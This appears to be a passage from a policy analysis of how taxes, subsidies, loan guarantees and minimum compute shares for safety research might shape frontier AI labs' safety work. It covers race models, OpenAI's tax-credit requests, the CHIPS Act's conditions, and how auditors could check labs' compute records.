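| Change the price of compute | Congress, through taxes or credits; chip and cloud companies, through their prices | Nothing, beyond responding to the price | There is no promise to break |
| Grant compute for safety work | Governments, foundations and cloud companies | Run only approved projects on it | The grantor checks the job logs |
| Attach terms to public credit or loan guarantees | A government agency with authority from Congress | Keep the terms for as long as the agreement lasts | Company reports, audits, whistleblowers |
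| Require a minimum safety share | Congress or a state legislature; the labs themselves, by agreement | Use a set percentage of all its compute for safety | Auditors check records of all the lab's compute |

Changing the price is the easiest option to administer because officials don't need to know what a lab does with its chips, but it can backfire for the same reason.

### When cheaper compute makes AI safer

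*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models labs that buy compute at a given price and split it between safety and performance. Better performance makes a lab more likely to win the race. The winner collects a prize unless there is a disaster, in which case every lab is harmed.

Cheaper compute lets a lab do more of both kinds of work. Extra safety work makes its models safer, but better performance may make them harder to control. Let *x* be the compute a lab uses for performance and *y* the compute it uses for safety. Then:

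*p = Bxᵝ*

*s = Ayᵅ / pᶿ*

Here *p* is performance, and *s* is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means four to one, or 80%. *β* and *α* measure how fast performance and safety improve with compute, *θ* measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises, and *A* and *B* are constants. When the labs are identical, a higher price for compute makes a disaster less likely only if:

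*θ > α/β*

Suppose *α* and *β* are both 0.5, so that quadrupling the compute for safety or performance work doubles what it achieves. Two labs each have four-to-one odds of avoiding a disaster, and a fall in the price of compute leads both to quadruple the compute they use for each kind of work. If *θ* is 2, the extra safety work doubles each lab's odds, but doubling performance divides them by four. The odds fall to two to one, and the chance that both labs avoid a disaster falls from 64% to 44%. If *θ* is 0.5, the same price cut improves the odds to about 5.7 to one and raises that chance to 72%.

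In the model itself, labs also change how they split their compute when the price changes. Jensen and colleagues solved for those choices numerically and found that the same condition held.

Nobody has measured *θ* for frontier models. Jensen and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models trained to be harmless improved with size about as fast as models trained to be helpful, which suggests that cheaper compute might do no harm. But teaching a model to refuse harmful requests is probably easier than controlling one that is smarter than its supervisors, so *θ* could be much higher for the risks that matter most.

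The model also assumes that labs can buy as much compute as they want at the market price. But chips were scarce in late 2026, so a modest tax or subsidy might have changed suppliers' profits more than the amount of compute labs used.

### Helping a leader or a laggard

A government could instead subsidise one lab's compute. In the model, a large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely. The lab's rivals can hardly compete, so it no longer has to hurry and can use its cheap compute for safety. A smaller subsidy can make a disaster more likely, because the lab improves its performance without getting far enough ahead to stop hurrying.

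If the subsidy has to be modest and *θ* is high, giving it to the leader is safer than giving it to the laggard. Jensen and colleagues show this with an example in which one lab is twice as productive as the other and the subsidy halves the price of compute. Helping the leader widens its lead and somewhat reduces the pressure on it, whereas helping the laggard narrows the gap and gives both labs a reason to neglect safety. At the highest values of *θ*, subsidising neither is safest. When *θ* is low and either lab could cause a disaster, helping the laggard is better, because a laggard far behind would be tempted to neglect safety.

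If safety gets much harder as models improve, cheaper compute for the weaker company could make both labs less careful. This is a reason to be wary of public support for OpenAI, which was well behind Anthropic financially in late 2026. Gan's race model also supports caution, because in it risk rises with the number of competitors.

In the model, subsidising the more careful lab often doesn't improve safety. A lab that is only slightly more worried than its rival may not do enough extra safety work to offset the safety work its rival skips to keep up. Helping the worried lab is reliably safer only if its rival thinks safety is nearly trivial and if only the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

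Jensen and colleagues got these results by testing many combinations of numbers and don't claim to have proved them. Labs in the model make a single decision, know everything about each other and can't leave the race. They care about performance only because it helps them win. A real lab that wanted advanced AI as soon as possible might use a huge lead to go even faster. The model also leaves out the danger of giving one company that much power.

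### OpenAI's requests for public support

In an October 2025 letter to the White House science office, OpenAI proposed lowering the cost of compute by extending a 35% tax credit for chip factories to AI data centres, server makers and parts for the electricity grid (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers*, 2025). Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI asks U.S. to expand CHIPS Act tax credit* gives the rate as 25%, which Congress set in 2022 and raised to 35% in July 2025 for factories that open from 2026. Congress would probably have to pass another law to cover data centres.

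Unlike the research credit, this credit pays cash to companies that owe no tax, so a lab with heavy losses could use it immediately. On a $10 billion data centre, it would be worth $3.5 billion, about nine times what Anthropic appears to have spent on safety compute in the first half of 2026.

However, the credit goes to whoever owns the building and equipment, and Anthropic rents nearly all of its infrastructure. OpenAI also relies heavily on data centres that its partners own. A landlord might pass on part of the saving as lower rent, but a safety condition on the landlord would not bind the lab unless the law required the landlord to include it in the lease.

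OpenAI argued that the credit would reduce the cost of capital and speed up construction. It would do both for every use of compute, so its effect on safety would depend on *θ*, as with any other price cut.

A suggestion that the government back OpenAI's borrowing caused a bigger row. On 5 November 2025, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that a federal "backstop" could help finance its chips, but retracted the remark within hours. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said the next day that there would be no federal bailout for AI. Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it had discussed guarantees only for chip factories. The letter recommends grants, loans and loan guarantees for makers of important components, Tom's Hardware reports, but does not request direct subsidies for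 OpenAI. That is consistent with Altman's statement, although OpenAI would benefit from cheaper components.

A company without a credit rating might accept serious conditions in exchange for a guarantee. If a guarantee cut the interest rate on $20 billion of debt from 10% to 6%, OpenAI would save $800 million a year.

The government would have trouble enforcing those conditions once it had guaranteed the loan. If it declared the borrower in default, it would have to repay the lenders itself, so it would be tempted to overlook a breach. In 2009, the US Energy Department guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel manufacturer. When Solyndra broke the terms in late 2010, the department renegotiated the loan and let new private lenders be repaid first. The company still went bankrupt in 2011.

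A smaller penalty would be easier to impose. The government could raise its fee for the guarantee while a lab was in breach, much as Broadcom can charge Anthropic more interest. It could also withhold approval for the next instalment of the loan.

### What became of the CHIPS Act's conditions

The chip-factory credit came from the CHIPS Act of 2022, which also provided $39 billion in grants and other support for semiconductor manufacturing. The Commerce Department attached many conditions to the grants.

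| Condition | What it required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Construction milestones | Reach agreed stages before each payment | The department dropped Intel's in August 2025 |
| Profit sharing | For awards above $150 million, pay back part of any returns well above forecast | The department dropped Intel's |
| Childcare | For requests above $150 million, submit a plan for workers' childcare | The White House sought to renegotiate such terms in early 2025 |
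| Limits on China | Avoid major expansion of chipmaking in China for ten years, or repay the award | Intel's new agreement kept restrictions on foreign expansion |
| Dividends and buybacks | Don't use the award to pay shareholders | Intel's new agreement kept this |

The department was fairly strict before it committed the money. It had offered Samsung up to $6.4 billion, but cut the final award to about $4.7 billion in December 2024 after the company scaled back its plans.

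The US government was much more lenient with Intel, which lost almost $19 billion in 2024 and postponed its new factories in Ohio. By August 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of a $7.9 billion award. The government then paid the remaining $5.7 billion early and added $3.2 billion from a related defence programme, in exchange for a stake of about 10%. It got shares that could rise in value, but gave up the right to withhold money if Intel missed its milestones. A government that had guaranteed OpenAI's debts might face a similar choice, because the company would be most likely to break its promises when it was short of cash.

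The conditions that survived were mostly written into the law. Congress set the limits on expansion in China with support from both parties, and the department defined them with figures for how much capacity a company could add. The department had added the childcare and profit-sharing terms on its own, so a later administration could drop them more easily. By the time of the Intel deal, no chipmaker was publicly known to have been required to repay an award for breaking the China limits. The limits may have deterred expansion, or companies may have had little reason to break them.

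A safety clause in a loan agreement would be more like the childcare plan, because a new administration could see it as unrelated to the loan's purpose. President Biden tried to set similar conditions in January 2025, when he ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centres. Developers would have had to meet security standards and evaluate the national security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July.

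Congress could make a safety condition last longer by writing it into law with a specific number. The tax credit for chip factories already works this way. A company that claims the credit has to repay it if it substantially expands chipmaking in China within ten years, and the tax authority enforces the rule.

### Why a condition on part of a lab's compute can fail

Even a strictly enforced condition may not produce any extra safety work. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for safety. The government subsidises 20,000 chips and requires the lab to use a quarter of those for safety. The lab moves its existing safety experiments onto 5,000 of the subsidised chips, and moves the work those chips were doing onto the chips it has freed. It has met the condition without running any more safety experiments, and it has more money to spend on capability research.

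Such a condition has an effect only if the subsidised fraction of the lab's compute, multiplied by the required safety share, exceeds the share the lab already devotes to safety. In the example, 20% times 25% is 5%, the same share the lab devoted to safety before the subsidy.

The exact share of Anthropic's compute that goes to research is unknown. If it was about 73%, then safety, which the company estimates used 6% of research compute, used about 4.4% of the total. The condition in the example would then require an increase of around 0.6 percentage points. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's third-quarter spending on compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion. The increase would therefore have cost about $60 million that quarter, while the subsidy would have covered about $2 billion of the company's compute.

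Compute grants work better for researchers outside the labs. A university group with no chips of its own can't withdraw them when a grant arrives. Most public compute programmes serve people like this:

- **United States:** The National Science Foundation's NAIRR pilot gives American researchers computing time from government agencies and companies. Its first call, in January 2024, asked for projects on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.
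- **Britain:** The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project offered up to £5 million of Amazon cloud credits alongside its grants.
- **California:** The state's AI safety law, SB 53, calls for a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, that would support the development of safe AI.

The safety terms in these programmes concern what researchers study and don't oblige frontier labs to do anything. The programmes are also small compared with what the labs spend on compute. Britain spent about £225 million on Isambard-AI, its most powerful public supercomputer for AI, which is less than Anthropic spent on compute every three days in the third quarter of 2026. Some safety experiments need access to a lab's unreleased models, which a public computer can't provide.

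### A minimum share of all compute

If a requirement covers all of a lab's compute, the lab can't meet it by moving jobs between chips. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that the US government make each lab use at least 25% of its compute for safety research and at least 70% to serve outside customers. That would leave at most 5% for capability research. A lab could also meet the safety requirement by donating compute to non-profit safety groups.

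The safety minimum would start much lower, at perhaps 5%, so that little harm would result even if labs misused all of it. To avoid arguments about which research counts as safety, labs would have to publish the results of everything they ran on this compute. They would also have to publish the code, with approved exceptions such as details of a model's design. Outside auditors with full access to the records could let a lab keep more private in particular cases, but they would make sure it published any advance in capability.

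A lab could still use its safety compute for capability research under this rule, but it would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that researchers might avoid testing safety methods on the lab's best models and production code because they would have to reveal too much, which could make their results less useful. Alternatively, auditors could check each project's purpose, estimate how much it helped the lab's commercial models, and adjust the minimum accordingly.

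At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, a 5% minimum for safety would cover almost $500 million of compute a quarter, and a 25% minimum almost $2.5 billion. If safety already takes about 4.4% of its compute, Anthropic is close to meeting the 5% minimum. The amount for the 25% minimum is about equal to Anthropic's adjusted operating profit for the quarter, although the lab would be diverting chips from other uses, not paying for more. OpenAI has no such profit to offset lost sales, while Google could offset them with income from the rest of its business.

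A minimum share of compute for safety costs the government little and applies to every lab at once, so no lab falls behind its domestic rivals by complying. But the share doesn't directly show how much effort goes into safety, because safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, according to Anthropic (reported in IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). Under a 25% minimum, a lab might have enough good ideas to use 10% of its chips well and then fill the other 15% with repetitive experiments. It could make better use of some of that 15% by monitoring its AI agents more closely, if the rule counted that as safety work.

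### Whether customers or researchers should give up the chips

With the 70% minimum for customers, the extra safety compute would have to come from capability research. A safety minimum alone would let the lab choose whether to take it from research or from customers. Gan compares these two sources using the allocation model discussed earlier, which follows one regulated lab until its AI surpasses the best human experts. The regulator in the model seeks the lowest risk of catastrophe without reducing customers' service by more than a set amount or delaying any advance by more than a year.

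Taking a small amount of compute from capability research reduces risk by about 25% more than taking it from customers, because slower progress gives safety researchers more time to learn before each advance. But it also delays the end of capability research, when its chips can serve customers. If all those chips can switch to customers immediately, customers lose about 1.7 times as much service from the delay as they would from giving up the compute directly. Taking compute from customers then sacrifices less service for the same reduction in risk. If none of the chips can switch, customers lose slightly less service when research gives up the compute, so taking it from research is better for both risk and service.

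The break-even point comes when about 63.5% of the lab's compute could serve customers after the research ends. Gan finds that several other things can change the answer:

- **How much compute research already uses:** Above the 64% share mentioned earlier, research should supply the safety compute however many chips could switch to customers.
- **How customers value extra compute:** The faster its value falls as they get more, the stronger the case for taking compute from research. Short-run estimates of demand for AI services point this way.
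- **How much safety work the government wants:** Once customers would lose about 30% of their service while capability research continues, research should contribute too.
- **How productive safety research is:** If it produces a tenth of the knowledge that Gan assumes, slowing capability research reduces risk less than taking compute from customers, because people live with each dangerous model for longer while researchers learn little.

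The result depends on the strong assumptions that rivals don't react, that officials can see exactly how the lab uses its chips, and that the danger ends when AI surpasses the experts. It also assumes that the lab's total compute grows at a fixed rate under any rule, although a real lab that lost sales might order less compute. Gan's starting risk of 75% matters less here, because a lower one wouldn't change the break-even point.

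The comparison is too rough to use as a formula, but it gives reason to doubt that a minimum safety share would slow capability research at both labs. If Anthropic values research compute above the revenue it could earn from customers, as Gan infers, it would probably meet the minimum by cutting the compute that serves customers rather than capability research. OpenAI needs revenue more urgently, so it might cut capability research first. A government that wanted both labs to slow this research would need either to protect customers' share of compute as well or to cap the compute used for capability research.

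Gan also tests fixed rules that a regulator chooses before knowing how well safety research works. In most cases, this uncertainty hardly matters. The exception is uncertainty about whether safety work also advances capability, which in the main case can leave catastrophe risk up to 5.9 percentage points higher than the regulator could have achieved.

### Whether cloud suppliers would enforce the terms

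Amazon, Google and Microsoft run many of the machines that labs use, so a government might ask these companies to check how labs use the compute. Gan cites research showing that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. They would find it much harder to tell whether a training run was for a safety experiment or a new product.

Compute suppliers would also lose money by punishing a lab. Anthropic has committed under contract to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033, or about $350 million a week if it spreads the spending evenly. Because Anthropic pays only for capacity that Google delivers, each week of suspended service could cost Google that much and might also reduce the value of its stake in Anthropic. Google also has a motive to be too strict, because it competes with Anthropic and could learn about Anthropic's research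 from detailed records.

Cloud companies sometimes enforce their terms against a customer. In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and not looked at the customer's data. But it acted only after the newspaper's report, and losing a customer the size of Anthropic would cost far more.

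A law could fine suppliers that ignored a breach. It would be simpler to have them report only how many chips each lab used and for how long. An auditor could then check those totals against the lab's own records for missing compute.

### Telling safety work from capability work

Outsiders can get a rough idea of a lab's priorities from what it publishes. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used an AI model to sort the titles of labs' publications into safety, capabilities and other work. This takes little effort, but a title doesn't show how much compute a project used, and labs differ in how they publish. According to the study, Google DeepMind's results shouldn't be compared directly with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, because DeepMind's titles came from an index of papers and the other labs' came from posts on their websites.

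To enforce a minimum share, an auditor would need records from inside the lab. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each lab log every computing job, including who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and with what code or data. The lab would use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs, then publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects classified as non-capability work. An outside auditor would check the results.

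The proposal includes an illustration of what a lab might report:

| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the data later used for training | 2% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder for a lab to relabel capability research as safety research, because showing some safety benefit isn't enough. The definition suits a cap on capability research better than a minimum for safety research, since a strict auditor wouldn't count useful safety work toward the minimum if it also made a model more capable.

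Anthropic would have to change how it keeps records, because it assesses its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", according to the share-sale filing that Gan quotes. But it has shown that AI can sort internal work on a large scale. Claude helped it classify about 15,000 research tasks from July 2026 by how much of the work AI had done, IT之家 reports. A regulator would want to repeat the exercise with a model that the lab hadn't built. Anthropic also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access similar to that of its own risk teams, and to have them monitor measures such as its compute allocation.

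A lab could still hide capability research by misclassifying it or by running it on another company's chips. The second method could be hard to spot because most of the supplier relationships Cape Fear Advisors found appeared in only one side's filings. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the totals where a false statement has legal consequences, at first in the safety framework that California requires and later in financial reports. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully themselves.

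Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could withstand a determined attempt to cheat, but they argue that stronger auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a lab's total compute, a lab required to use at least 5% for safety could report full compliance while doing no safety work. Under a 25% minimum, a lab that exploited the whole error would still have to use 19% of its compute for safety.
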